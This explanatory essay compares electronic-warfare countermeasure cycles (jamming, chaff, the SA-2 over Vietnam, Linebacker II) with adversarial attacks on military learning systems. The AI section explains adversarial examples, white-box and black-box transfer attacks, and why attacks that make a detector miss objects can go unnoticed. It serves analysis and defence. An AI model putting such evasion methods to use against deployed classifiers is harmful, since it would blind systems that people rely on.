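# Electronic warfare's countermeasure cycles as a model for military AI competition

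## What is a countermeasure cycle, and why compare it with AI?

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio waves and similar radiation in war. One side uses them to find targets, guide weapons and pass messages, and the other tries to disrupt or exploit that use. An electronic countermeasure is any step that stops an enemy sensor or guidance link from working properly. A counter-countermeasure is a change to a sensor, weapon or tactic that restores its performance against a countermeasure. The two tend to alternate. After a new weapon enters service, the enemy finds a countermeasure, the weapon's owner responds with a counter-countermeasure, and the enemy looks for another countermeasure. This repeated sequence is a countermeasure cycle.

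Armed forces are investing in software that learns from data, partly to pick out targets in more images and signals than people have time to study. Researchers have found that such software can make gross errors when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, suggests that the history of electronic warfare may be a reasonable guide to how this contest will develop. Judging that suggestion requires some knowledge of how electronic warfare works, beginning with radar.

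### How a radar finds a target, and how to stop it

A radar's antenna sends out short pulses of radio energy in a narrow beam. When a pulse strikes an aircraft, a tiny part of the energy comes back as an echo. The direction of the beam gives the aircraft's bearing, and the echo's delay gives its distance. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that arrives 200 microseconds after the pulse was sent has travelled 60 km out and back, and the aircraft is 30 km away. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the aircraft is approaching or receding.

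Search radars sweep a beam around the sky to find aircraft. Tracking radars follow one aircraft and measure its position many times a second, so that a gun crew or a missile's guidance computer can aim at where it is about to be. German air defences in the Second World War used both types. Their early-warning radar, Freya, had a range of 75 miles but could not measure height, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an RAF officer's study of the night bombing of Germany. The smaller Würzburg reached only about 25 miles but measured an aircraft's position and height very precisely.

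Noise jamming means transmitting random signals on a radar's frequency to drown out the target's echo. A radar can detect an echo only if it stands out above the receiver's background noise, and the jammer raises that noise. The jammer's operator has limited power and must choose how widely to spread it. The U.S. Air Force Academy's cadet lesson *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* describes three methods. Spot jamming puts all the power into one narrow band and overwhelms it, but a radar that can change frequency can escape. Barrage jamming covers the whole band, leaving the radar no clear frequency, but a jammer that covers ten times the bandwidth puts only about a tenth of the power into the channel the radar is using. The third method sweeps a narrow spot back and forth, jamming each channel part of the time.

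Deception jamming leaves the radar screen readable but adds false echoes that give a wrong range, direction or speed. In one common form, the jammer copies the radar's pulse and sends it back, at first in time with the true echo and then with a slightly longer delay each time. The tracking circuit follows the stronger copy, so the range it reports drifts away from the aircraft's true range.

Chaff consists of strips of reflecting material that produce false radar echoes without a transmitter. A strip reflects best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so the people who cut it must know roughly which wavelength the enemy uses. A bundle of strips bursts into a cloud that looks like a large aircraft on radar, and many clouds can hide a formation.

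Each of these techniques can be countered. Radar designers can add frequencies, or filter out echoes that drift at the speed of the wind. Jamming also has a drawback when the jammer is on the aircraft it protects. As radartutorial.eu's *Self Protection Jammer* explains, the interference then comes from exactly the direction of the aircraft, so the radar crew can't measure its range but still know its bearing. Two radars some distance apart can locate the aircraft by finding where their bearings cross. A missile can also steer towards the source of the jamming, which engineers call home-on-jam.

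### Why a jammer loses at short range

The contest between a noise jammer and a radar has a simple mathematical core. For a jammer carried by the target aircraft, the ratio of jamming power to echo power in the radar's receiver is

J/S = (Pj · Gj · 4π · R² · Br) / (Pt · Gt · σ · Bj)

where

- J is the jamming power and S the power of the target's echo, both as the radar receives them;
- Pj is the jammer's transmitter power and Gj its antenna gain, that is, how strongly the antenna concentrates the power towards the radar;
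- Pt and Gt are the same two quantities for the radar;
- R is the distance between radar and aircraft;
- σ is the target's radar cross-section, the area that expresses how strongly it reflects;
- Br is the bandwidth of the radar's receiver and Bj the bandwidth over which the jammer spreads its power (at least as wide as Br).

The R² in the numerator gives the jammer an enormous advantage at long range, which shrinks as the aircraft flies towards the radar. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer* explains why. The radar's energy has to travel to the aircraft and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The jammer's energy makes the trip only once, so it weakens with the square.

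Take an illustrative case. A radar transmits 600 kW with a gain of 10,000, the aircraft has a cross-section of 10 m², and its jammer radiates 1 kW towards the radar (Pj and Gj multiplied together). The jamming covers 20 times the radar's bandwidth, so only a twentieth of it counts. Suppose the jamming must be 10 times as strong as the echo to hide it, which is close to the figure that the Academy's lesson gives for a modern radar. Setting J/S to 10 and solving for distance gives

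R² = (10 × 600,000 × 10,000 × 10 × 20) / (1,000 × 4π) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁸ m²

and R comes to about 31 km. This is the burn-through range, usually described as the distance inside which a radar's echo from a target exceeds the target's jamming. Strictly, this radar sees through the jamming somewhat before that point, because its processing can pick an echo out of stronger noise. At 100 km the jamming is about 105 times as strong as the echo and the aircraft is safe from view. At 31 km the radar crew see it again, although the two signals do not become equal until about 10 km. For scale, 31 km is also about the reach of the SA-2, the Soviet missile that American crews met over North Vietnam.

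The jammer's designer can shorten the burn-through range, but halving it takes four times the power. Narrowing the jamming to the radar's exact bandwidth would cut the range to 7 km, until the radar changed frequency. Using an aircraft with a tenth of the radar cross-section would cut it to about 10 km. No finite amount of power reduces it to zero. Moving the jammer to a separate aircraft that stays well back doesn't remove the limit either, because the jamming then reaches the radar at a constant strength while the attackers' echoes grow stronger as they approach.

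Physics limits the jammer, and engineers on both sides can estimate where that limit lies before anyone fires. This limit also partly explains the appeal of deception, which corrupts the radar's measurement instead of trying to overpower the echo at every range.

### Window, 1943

The first complete cycle with good records took place over Germany. By 1942 the Luftwaffe had covered the approaches with a belt of boxes, each about 20 miles wide. Freya radar gave the first warning, one Würzburg radar tracked a bomber, a second tracked a German fighter, and a controller on the ground directed the fighter until it was within sight of the bomber. From February 1942 the fighters also received their own small radar, Lichtenstein. Bomber Command's losses rose from 2.5 per cent of aircraft per raid to 3.7 per cent that spring, and to about 5 per cent from June. O'Dell reports that the RAF believed losses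 of 5 per cent over three months reduced a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level, and that 7 per cent made it ineffective.

British crews first replied by flying in a dense stream through a single box, because each box could handle only a few bombers at once. To go further, they had to identify the German equipment. In 1942 a Wellington bomber full of receivers flew with a raid towards Frankfurt to trace an unidentified signal on 490 megahertz. The signal grew stronger, and then a night fighter attacked. The crew ditched off Dover with proof that the signal came from the fighter's radar. In December the RAF began to jam Freya, and the Germans started a long programme of moving their radars to other frequencies.

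Window, the British name for chaff, came next. National Geographic's *The bombing of Hamburg foreshadowed the horrors of Hiroshima* credits the idea to the scientist Joan Curran. It was ready by early 1942, but the RAF held it back for more than a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007), this was mainly for fear that the Germans would copy it and ruin Britain's own radar defences. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, thought this foolish because an equally advanced enemy had probably thought of it too.

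On the night of 24 July 1943, RAF crews on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of aluminium strips, one a minute. The strips filled the screens of the German Würzburg radars with false echoes and disrupted the fighters' radars too. Searchlights moved aimlessly, and British listeners heard the ground controllers' confusion. The RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft, according to HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. Over three night raids it lost 57 aircraft in 2,355 sorties, or 2.4 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids on the city. The second of the three raids started a firestorm that killed more than 40,000 people.

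The loss rate rose within a week, from 1.5 per cent on the first raid to 2.9 per cent across the other two, which lost 45 aircraft in 1,564 sorties. Three nights are too few to prove that the Germans were already adapting, and fires and weather also affect what a fighter pilot can see.

The Luftwaffe's quickest answers were tactical, since fighters could leave the boxes if these no longer worked. The Australian War Memorial's *Striking by Night* describes two methods: "wild boar", in which fighters roamed freely over the burning target, hunting for bombers, and "tame boar", in which controllers sent radar-equipped fighters into the bomber stream along its route. Technical changes took longer. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history that looks back to this period, lists radars on wavelengths that the chaff strips did not match,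 and fighters with enough fuel to wait for the chaff to disperse. *Luftwaffe responses*, a page on the enthusiast site gyges.dk and a weaker source, shows a fighter carrying the new SN-2 radar beside the older set, so that strips cut for one would leave the other working.

German stations also tracked British bombers by the transmissions from the navigation radars and jammers they now carried. Window's advantage lasted roughly half a year. By early 1944 Bomber Command's losses had reached their highest level of the war, and Harris had to withdraw a third of his bombers from operations.

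From April 1944 the advantage swung back to the RAF, but the causes are disputed. The usual account stresses Germany's fuel shortage and the loss of its early-warning stations to advancing armies. O'Dell argues that a dedicated British force of jamming and intruder aircraft mattered more. His best evidence is a set of trials in June 1945, when British and German staff ran Bomber Command's tactics against the largely intact German control system in Denmark and the jamming still disrupted it. The trials are good evidence that the jamming worked, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered compared with the fuel shortage, which they did not reproduce.

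### Systems that learn from data

In a learned system, a computer fits the rules for recognising or deciding to data instead of following rules written by engineers. The standard example is a classifier, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, treat as a function f that assigns an input x, such as an email, to a class y, such as spam or legitimate. Developers collect examples whose class they know, and a training program adjusts f until it separates them well. In the simplest version, f(x) = sign(w·x + b). Each feature of the input, such as the presence of the word "cheap", has a weight in w. The program adds the weighted features and a constant b, and the sign of the total decides the class. Neural networks, the usual choice for images, chain many such sums together and can have millions of weights. All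 these methods assume that the inputs they receive in use resemble the training data, but an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a learned system get it wrong. A spammer who knows that a filter penalizes "cheap" writes "che4p", which people can still read. Against a neural network, the attacker calculates which way to change each pixel of an image to increase the network's error, then changes the pixels slightly in that direction. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace such attacks on spam filters to 2004; the subject drew wide attention from 2014, when researchers made image-recognition networks fail with changes too slight for people to notice. An enemy in the field can rarely reach the pixels inside a sensor, so he has to change the object with paint, stickers or reflectors. Zhang and colleagues cite a successful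 example, a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a vision program label it a rifle. They also think that academic work overstates the danger from attacks meant to hide objects, because simpler concealment is often cheaper and works better.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target system: the training data, the features, the learning method and the final weights. The attacker can therefore calculate the most damaging changes directly. Few real attackers know this much, but Biggio and Roli recommend testing against this case because it gives a worst-case estimate of how far performance can fall.

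In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. He trains a substitute model on his own data, makes adversarial examples that fool it, and uses them on the real target. Many also fool the target, a tendency known as transfer. In a small test by the RAND team, such attacks did nearly as much damage as white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model. If he can also send the target inputs and see its outputs, he can improve the substitute. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a program that sorts animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Real attackers usually fall somewhere between the black-box and white-box cases.

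### The analogy and its sources

Zhang and colleagues at RAND focus their comparison on tempo. Citing a 2017 work by Price, they draw from the radio and radar contest of the Second World War the importance of quickly recognising that the enemy has defeated a device, withdrawing it and issuing a new one. They fit these steps to the American strategist John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop, in which the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage. On this view, both sides will fail often, and how soon they recover matters most.

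They then give times for the steps of the loop when an AI system is under attack. Developing a patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks. Deploying it takes hours if it is only software, and weeks if people need training. That is faster than building a new radar and fitting it to a fleet of night fighters. They add that once someone has detected an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial.

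The RAND team gives no such figure for the first step, noticing an attack. It calls the time this takes "highly variable" and says it depends on luck, how often somebody checks the output, and statistical alarms. The comparison seems weakest here. Window filled screens with false echoes, so every controller could see that something was wrong. The attacks that the RAND team studied make a detector miss an object, and an empty list of detections looks the same whether or not anything is there. Being able to patch a fault in hours helps little if nobody notices it for months.

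Biggio and Roli, without referring to radar, describe a similar cycle in computer security. In this reactive arms race, the attacker studies the defence and builds an attack, the designer studies the attack and builds a new defence, and each learns only from what has already happened. Spam filters, for example, could read text, so from about 2005 spammers put their text into images. Designers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Designers next trained classifiers to recognise spam images by their appearance. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues are not sure that the filters caused the decline, because images also took spammers more time and bandwidth to send.

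The alternative is a proactive arms race. Before putting a system into service, its designers model the likely attacker, simulate attacks, add countermeasures where needed, and repeat the exercise on the new design. Electronic warfare has long had a similar practice. Nalty notes that before the Vietnam War, American crews tested their jammers on American radars, which stood in for the enemy's much as a black-box attacker's home-made model stands in for the target. In both fields, the exercise covers only the attacks that someone has thought of. Biggio and colleagues claim only that it slows the cycle, by making each new attack require more time, skill and money.

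None of these works tests the analogy. The RAND team gives it a few paragraphs and a diagram, and the two works on machine learning share some authors and draw mostly on spam and malicious software. AI also lacks an equivalent of electronic warfare's burn-through range, a known point at which the countermeasure must fail. Still, the comparison is specific enough to yield four predictions that could prove wrong.

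1. Leads are temporary. Window's clear advantage lasted about half a year. An attack on learned systems, or a defence of them, that held for many years against informed opponents would count against the analogy.
2. Fast repair keeps losses tolerable. Each side will lose some rounds, and the damage should depend mainly on the time between the enemy's success and the fix, including the time it takes to notice.
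3. Knowledge of enemy equipment drives each round. The RAF could not jam the night fighters' radar until the Wellington crew had identified its signal. If attacks transfer easily between learned systems, this kind of knowledge should matter less for them than it did for radars.
4. General design outlasts specific fixes. Moving Freya to a new frequency helped only until British jammers found the frequency, whereas more transmitter power, or the ability to change frequency at will, makes trouble for any noise jammer. The counterpart in AI would be a way of building or training models that resists whole classes of attack and stays useful after patches for single attacks have expired.

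## How did missiles and jammers adapt to each other over North Vietnam?

The Soviet-built SA-2 missile brought down its first American aircraft over North Vietnam on 24 July 1965. The United States had been bombing the country since March in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, and four F-4 fighters were flying west of Hanoi to protect the bombers. A reconnaissance aircraft detected a missile battery's radar and radioed a warning. Shortly afterwards, one of the pilots saw two missiles climbing towards the formation. The first exploded beneath an F-4, destroying it and hitting the other three with fragments. One of the destroyed aircraft's two crewmen apparently died in the crash, and the other spent almost eight years as a prisoner.

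The contest between American aircraft and these missiles lasted until the end of 1972, with a long pause in the middle. Nalty describes each side's moves in detail. He worked from American records, without the most secret signals intelligence, so he mostly dates North Vietnamese responses to when Americans noticed them, and some may have started earlier.

### How the SA-2 worked

The missile was about 10.6 metres long and carried a warhead that was lethal within roughly 50 metres. It had no seeker. A crew on the ground steered it by radio, in three steps:

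1. A radar called Fan Song tracked the aircraft. One of its two trough-shaped antennas swept from side to side to measure direction and range, and the other swept up and down to measure height.
2. A radio beacon in the missile sent out a signal, so that the same antennas could track the missile as well.
3. A computer compared the two tracks, worked out where they should meet, and sent steering commands to the missile through a separate transmitter.

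A separate search radar, with about three times Fan Song's range, first found the aircraft. The Fan Song crew then needed about 75 seconds to pick up the target, lock on and launch. They could fire several missiles five seconds apart, but only at one target at a time. The missile could reach aircraft up to about 31 km away, but could not hit anything closer than about 9 km because it needed that distance to drop its booster, arm its warhead and come under control. In 1965, Fan Song could not track a fast aircraft below about 900 metres.

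The system therefore depended on three signals: the tracking beam, the missile's beacon and the steering commands. Each could reveal the battery, and the Americans eventually jammed two of them.

### Move 1: flying under the radar

The radar couldn't see low aircraft, so the simplest countermeasure was to fly low. On 27 July 1965, 46 F-105 fighter-bombers attacked two missile sites at heights of 15 to 30 metres. Anti-aircraft gunners shot down four and damaged a fifth, which collided with its escort on the way home. In all, the force lost six aircraft, and five men were killed or captured. Photographs later suggested that one of the sites might have been a decoy. Navy squadrons tried the same tactic in August and lost five aircraft and two pilots without finding any launchers.

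The North Vietnamese could counter low flying immediately because their guns were already in place. According to Nalty, light guns accounted for 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965. The missile did much of its damage indirectly, by forcing aircraft down to where the guns could hit them. For the rest of the war, countermeasures against the SA-2 were valuable mainly because they let crews fly higher.

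### Move 2: warning the pilot

Fan Song's operators doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch to track the target more precisely. The steering signal began no more than four seconds after launch. A radar warning receiver, a device that tells an aircrew which radars are illuminating the aircraft, could detect both signals. The pilot then looked for the missile and made a hard diving or climbing turn that it couldn't follow.

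The North Vietnamese responded by hiding the first signal. A search radar or a nearby early-warning radar tracked the aircraft and passed the data to the missile crew, while Fan Song stayed switched on but sent no power to its antennas. When the aircraft came within range, the operator started transmitting at the higher pulse rate, so the receiver had no doubling of the rate to detect.

In Smithsonian magazine's *The Missile Men of North Vietnam*, Nguyen Van Phiet, a retired North Vietnamese missile officer, describes a method similar to the one in the American account. His crews tracked an aircraft until it was about 25 miles away, switched off their radar, calculated the aircraft's path, and switched the radar on again to attack. He remembers waiting until the aircraft was little more than a mile away, which can't be right if the missile needed 9 km to become effective.

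### Move 3: jamming from a distance

The Air Force's main jamming aircraft was the EB-66, a converted light bomber. The first ones reached Thailand in May 1965, but they mostly listened for enemy radars. A version with up to 23 jamming and chaff devices followed in October. These aircraft circled at a distance from the target and transmitted noise while the fighter-bombers attacked.

The EB-66's position and heading limited how well it could jam a radar. The jamming worked best when the attacking aircraft were on the line between the EB-66 and the enemy radar, because the radar then had to detect them through the noise. The EB-66's antennas also radiated most strongly to the sides, so planners tried to send the jammers in pairs and time their circuits to keep one always side-on to the radar.

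The North Vietnamese couldn't easily stop the jamming, but they could force the jamming aircraft farther away. In February 1966 a missile shot down an EB-66 about 260 km south of Hanoi, in an area the Americans had thought fairly safe. New missile sites then spread south and west. When the EB-66s moved to safer areas and the Air Force withdrew their fighter escort, North Vietnamese MiG fighters attacked them. By July 1967 the EB-66s were circling so far away that their jamming no longer affected the missile and gun radars around Hanoi, though they could still jam early-warning and search radars. A later change of orbit brought them somewhat closer. Nalty concludes that by 1968 the EB-66 did only what the enemy allowed.

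### Move 4: hunting the radar

The Americans needed six to eight hours to take photographs, find a missile battery in them and send a strike. Drones that tempted radar crews to transmit cut this to about three hours, but a battery could still pack up and leave in that time.

The Air Force responded with the Wild Weasel, a two-seat fighter with receivers that showed the direction of a Fan Song signal. An officer in the back seat read the receivers while the pilot flew and searched for the site. The first four aircraft reached Thailand in November 1965. One was lost on 20 December, and the group destroyed its first missile site two days later. The crew on that flight approached through valleys, rising above each ridge just long enough to take a new bearing.

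In April 1966 the Weasels began firing the Shrike, an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions. It was awkward to use because the receivers gave the radar's direction but not its distance. The crew had to fly straight at the radar and then lob the missile upwards at an angle taken from a table, which assumed that the radar was at sea level. In the first three months, crews launched 107 Shrikes and scored one confirmed hit and 38 probable ones.

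The radar operators soon learned to recognise a Shrike launch on their screens and switch off, which left the missile with nothing to follow. They also cut their transmissions from 10 or 12 minutes to three minutes or less, and often stopped transmitting while the Weasels were overhead. By mid-August 1966, only four of the 11 newer Weasels sent to Thailand that summer could still fly.

This reply made missile crews less accurate, because they saw less of their target. The Weasels learned to exploit that, and between the summer of 1966 and the following spring their main task shifted from destroying radars to keeping them silent, which they could sometimes do with a feint. From April to June 1968 they fired 35 Shrikes in southern North Vietnam. Air Force analysts found no damage, but they found that operators were transmitting in short, irregular bursts and had more trouble burning through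 the jamming. Shrikes and jamming worked better together than either did alone, because silence protected operators from the Shrike but they had to transmit for longer to see through the jamming.

A second anti-radiation missile, the Standard ARM, entered combat in March 1968. It had a memory that kept it on course after the target radar switched off. In his account of raids in December 1971, Nalty reports that when the North Vietnamese shut down one radar, they began transmitting from a similar one elsewhere to draw the missile away.

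### Move 5: a jammer for every aircraft

A jamming pod is a jammer in a streamlined container carried under an aircraft. The Air Force first sent pods to Vietnam in spring 1965 but withdrew them because they couldn't withstand the stress of high-speed flight. Twenty-five stronger pods arrived in September 1966, and F-105 crews tested them on 19 four-aircraft missions over defended targets.

The most informative of these missions attacked an oil depot south of Hanoi on 8 October. In one group of four aircraft, two had no working jammer. One of these met a MiG, a missile and accurate shellfire, and the other came under comparably heavy fire. The two with working jammers met only light to moderate fire. Another group, whose jammers all worked, flew straight to the target at 3,700 to 4,900 metres and saw no missiles or shells. These comparisons were small and uncontrolled, but the aircraft in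 the first group were at least attacking the same place on the same day.

The pods transmitted noise, so they too had a burn-through range, which Nalty puts at 15 to 18 km for an aircraft with two pods in level flight. That is well within the SA-2's reach, but the jamming still reduced the time the missile crew had to launch. At 900 km/h, an aircraft flying straight towards the battery would cover the distance from burn-through to the edge of the missile's 9 km dead zone in about 20 to 40 seconds, while a Fan Song crew starting from nothing needed 75 seconds to launch.

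The jamming pods on a single aircraft were weak, and their noise revealed the aircraft's direction. Pilots therefore flew in loose formations of four so that their jamming overlapped and came from a wide area. One wing's standard formation was 900 to 1,200 metres across and about 230 metres from top to bottom. The radar operator saw a broad patch of noise instead of four separate aircraft.

The protection came at a price:

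- **Manoeuvre.** A steeply banked turn pointed the strongest jamming away from the radar. Holding the formation also made it harder to watch for MiGs coming from behind.
- **Load.** Pods added drag and took the place of bombs or fuel.
- **Accuracy.** From the pod formation, pilots sometimes had to dive at only 30 degrees, when 45 to 60 was ideal. Many left the formation about a minute before diving, and lost some of its protection.
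- **Warning.** Early pods drowned out the aircraft's own warning receiver. Technicians rewired the controls so that the pilot could pause the jamming and listen.

Most pilots thought this tradeoff worthwhile. Pods let them attack from above the worst of the light anti-aircraft fire, and low-level bombing under heavy fire had never been very accurate anyway. Nalty reports one comparison of losses in the same region, in which the loss rate before pods became standard was four times the rate afterward. He calls this far from conclusive. The targets, the weather, the number of aircraft and the experience of both sides had also changed.

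North Vietnamese operators responded by tracking the jamming to its source. They aimed at its centre and found the range by crossing bearings from separate sites linked by radio or telephone. This was less accurate than normal tracking, but it gave pilots less warning and Shrike missiles less radar signal to home on.

In November 1967, missiles brought down eight American aircraft in four days despite their jamming pods. Investigators found that some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the jammed band. The bombers had also bunched together during attacks directed by ground radar, which made the source of the noise easier to pinpoint. Headquarters immediately ordered crews to spread out and retune their pods.

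### Move 6: jamming the missile's beacon

In December 1967 the Americans began to jam the missile's beacon as well as the beam that tracked the aircraft. If the Fan Song radar measured the missile's position incorrectly, its computer would send the wrong steering commands, even when the radar was tracking the aircraft accurately.

From then until 1 April 1968, batteries fired some 495 missiles at F-105s on Iron Hand missions, the Air Force's name for attacks on radars and missile sites, and downed only three aircraft. Two of the three had been jamming the tracking beam instead of the beacon. Nalty does not say how many aircraft used each kind of jamming, so these figures don't give a loss rate for either. The crews were also unusually practised at spotting and dodging missiles, which may have helped keep losses low.

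In 1968 the North Vietnamese began fitting an optical sight to Fan Song, so that an operator could follow an aircraft by eye. The sight was immune to jamming and worked against aircraft as low as 300 metres, though only in clear weather. It also made ambushes possible, because one site could switch on its radar to hold the pilots' attention while another aimed by eye and fired from a different direction.

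The optical sight replaced the beam that tracked the aircraft, but missile crews still needed the missile's beacon to follow its flight. In 1972 American crews called beacon jamming the only electronic countermeasure that worked against optically guided missiles. A direct response to beacon jamming may have come only in December 1972, when the Americans suspected that some missiles carried a stronger beacon.

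### The pause and the return

President Johnson limited the bombing in April 1968 and ended the campaign that autumn. Over the next three years, American aircraft mostly met isolated missile batteries near the borders, and crews let some habits lapse. Robert Belli, a Wild Weasel pilot, had no jamming pod when a missile shot him down in December 1971. He said lessons had been "learned and forgotten" because the threat was light and crews turned over rapidly.

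Heavy bombing resumed in the spring of 1972, after North Vietnam invaded the South. The old pod formation left crews with a poor view behind them, and MiGs shot down 15 American aircraft in May and June. The fighter wings changed to a wider, weaving formation that let pilots watch for attacks from behind while keeping their jamming overlapped.

The Americans also used far more chaff than before. Fighters dropped it in corridors some 55 to 65 km long for the attacking aircraft to fly through. A study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found that, of the missiles that missed, 22.5 per cent passed within about 60 metres of the aircraft outside the corridors, compared with 6.5 per cent inside them. But a corridor also showed the defenders where the attack was heading, and wind could tear holes in the chaff.

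Meanwhile, a new radar signal appeared at North Vietnamese missile sites in a frequency band far from the heavily jammed ones. Nalty is inconsistent about whether the North Vietnamese had modified Fan Song or a gun-control radar to produce it. American crews responded with a jammer built to counter the radars in enemy fighters.

The dates in his history allow rough estimates of how long each reply took:

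| Move | In use from | Reply | Evident by | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2 missile | July 1965 | First Wild Weasel success | December 1965 | 5 months |
| SA-2 missile | July 1965 | Workable jamming pods | October 1966 | 15 months |
| EB-66 with heavy jamming equipment | October 1965 | Missiles and MiGs drive it out of effective range | July 1967 | 21 months; first loss to a missile after 4 |
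| Shrike, as used by the Air Force | April 1966 | Short transmissions and quick shutdowns | Spring 1967 at the latest | Under a year |
| Jamming pods as standard equipment | Early 1967 | Changed frequency and tracking of the noise | November 1967 | 10 months |
| Jamming of the tracking beam | Early 1967 | Optical sight | 1968 | 1 to 2 years |
| Beacon jamming | December 1967 | Suspected stronger beacon | December 1972 | 5 years, mostly without heavy bombing |
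| MiG attacks on pod formations | May 1972 | Weaving formations | Summer 1972 | Weeks |

New orders could take effect within weeks, and sometimes at once, while new equipment usually took several months to two years. The receivers of Move 2 are left out because no source gives a firm date for the reply. The five-year gap is a poor measure of how fast either side's engineers could work, because they had less reason to hurry during the pause.

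### Linebacker II, December 1972

When peace talks stalled at the end of 1972, President Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. The operation, Linebacker II, ran for 11 nights between 18 and 29 December, with a break on the 25th. The B-52s flew in groups of three, called cells, so that their jamming overlapped. Seventeen B-52s had bombed Haiphong that April without loss.

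But on 22 November a North Vietnamese missile crew had destroyed a B-52 for the first time by exploiting a weakness in its jamming. They followed the jamming across their screen and let the bomber drop its bombs. As it turned for home, it banked about 45 degrees, which pointed the strongest part of its jamming away from the site. The crew transmitted with their Fan Song radar just long enough to fix the bomber's position, then fired two missiles.

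Crews could also estimate the range without transmitting at all. The jamming gave them the bomber's direction and its angle above the horizon, and they knew that B-52s usually attacked from about 10.7 km up. The distance is then

distance = height / sin(angle above the horizon)

By always flying at the same height, the bombers gave away much of the information their jammers were meant to hide. For example, a bomber 10.7 km up, seen at 30 degrees above the horizon, is 21.4 km away. If it is flying 500 metres lower, that estimate is too high by 1 km.

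The bombers' routes were predictable too. Drenkowski and Grau, in *Patterns and Predictability*, describe long lines of B-52s flying to Hanoi on the first three nights by the same route, at the same height and times. Missiles shot down three on the first night, none on the second and six on the third. The lack of losses on the second night seemed to confirm that the tactics were sound. On the third night, after the first wave lost three bombers, commanders turned back the second wave but sent the third in the same way.

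The two histories give different reasons for the bombers' sharp turn after bombing. Nalty says that planners knew the turn weakened the jamming but thought it worthwhile to leave missile range sooner. Drenkowski, who flew both B-52s and fighters in Vietnam, thinks the turn was left over from nuclear bombing, where a crew had to turn away from the blast. Both could be true, since planners may have kept the old procedure because it got the bombers out of missile range sooner.

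According to Drenkowski and Grau, the defenders also benefited from a test that B-52 crews had to run before reaching enemy airspace. The crews switched on all their jammers, which filled North Vietnamese radar screens with noise about half an hour before the attack, when the bombers were still too far away for the jamming to protect them.

The Americans changed their tactics several times in eight days:

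- **19 December.** Planners put the bombers into a narrower band of heights to keep them close to the chaff, and doubled the gap between cells to four minutes.
- **21 December.** They cut the gap to between 90 and 120 seconds and spread the heights out again. Crews moved one jammer from the tracking beam to the missile's beacon. Most of the bombers flew on over the sea after bombing instead of turning sharply.
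- **24 December.** Fighters began laying chaff in broad blankets instead of corridors, and the bombers dropped some of their own.
- **26 December.** After several nights away from Hanoi, planners sent 120 bombers against ten targets in 15 minutes, with varied heights and several approach routes. Crews moved most of their jammers back to the tracking beam.

Some of these changes reversed others. The causes of the losses weren't immediately clear, and the Air Force's analysis of the first night arrived only on the 23rd. It showed that all three bombers had been hit in the turn and had come from cells with no jammers set against the missile's beacon. That seemed to support moving more jammers to the beacon. Then tests in Florida showed that the B-52's antennas were badly placed for beacon jamming, which is one reason crews switched most of those jammers back.

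Other causes of the losses also took time to emerge. On the third night, planners meant to cover 27 of the 33 bomber cells with chaff, but wind scattered it, and only four cells were inside it when they dropped their bombs and turned. Five of the nine bombers lost in the first three nights carried an older type of jammer, fitted to only 41 of the 207 B-52s in the region. This is a small sample, but commanders kept aircraft with the older jammer away from Hanoi for the rest of the operation.

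### The view from the ground

North Vietnamese and Soviet accounts agree with the American ones that the raids followed patterns. Phiet told Smithsonian magazine that his men feared the B-52 at first because the Americans called it invincible, but knew after the first night that they could destroy it. General Anatoliy Khyupenen, who led the Soviet air-defence advisers in Hanoi, reported that American aviation followed set "templates", which helped the defenders detect and oppose the raids. He singled out jammers switched on too early, but judged the chaff particularly effective.

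These accounts are less reliable about which aircraft were shot down. Phiet says that his first victim was an F-105 on 22 October 1966, but American records show none lost over North Vietnam that day, though one was lost the day before. The Vietnamese authorities also closely monitor what veterans say about the war. Another veteran, friendly at first, later told the magazine's reporter that officials had ordered him to say nothing more.

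Sources also disagree on how many B-52s were destroyed. The Air Force's final figure is 15, and North Vietnam claimed 34. Drenkowski and Grau estimate between 22 and 27, partly because they count bombers that landed but were too badly damaged to fly again. They also attribute one of the losses on 27 December to a MiG, while Nalty attributes all 15 to missiles.

By its own count, the Air Force lost bombers on about 3 per cent of sorties on the first three nights and about 1.3 per cent on the last four. The new tactics may deserve only part of the credit, because missile crews also fired fewer missiles. Nalty counts 567 on the first three nights and 212 on the last four, so each missile was about as likely to bring down a bomber at the end as at the beginning. He thinks the defenders were running out of missiles because the Americans had mined the ports, cut railways and roads, and bombed the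 sites that supported the batteries. Smithsonian magazine, citing the author Phil Chinnery, gives a higher total for the whole operation, 1,242 missiles against Nalty's 882, but no nightly figures.

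## Why did Israel have no answer to the SA-6 in 1973?

Israeli pilots had also faced the SA-2, and by 1973 they had largely learned to cope with it. Israel and Egypt fought the War of Attrition along the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970. Egypt's SA-2s and newer SA-3s steadily brought down Israeli aircraft, even though the United States had supplied Israel with jamming equipment. A ceasefire in August 1970 gave both sides three years to prepare for the next war. On 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked across the canal and Syria on the Golan Heights, both in territory that Israel had captured in 1967. Israel began the war with about 350 combat aircraft and lost roughly 100 of them in 19 days.

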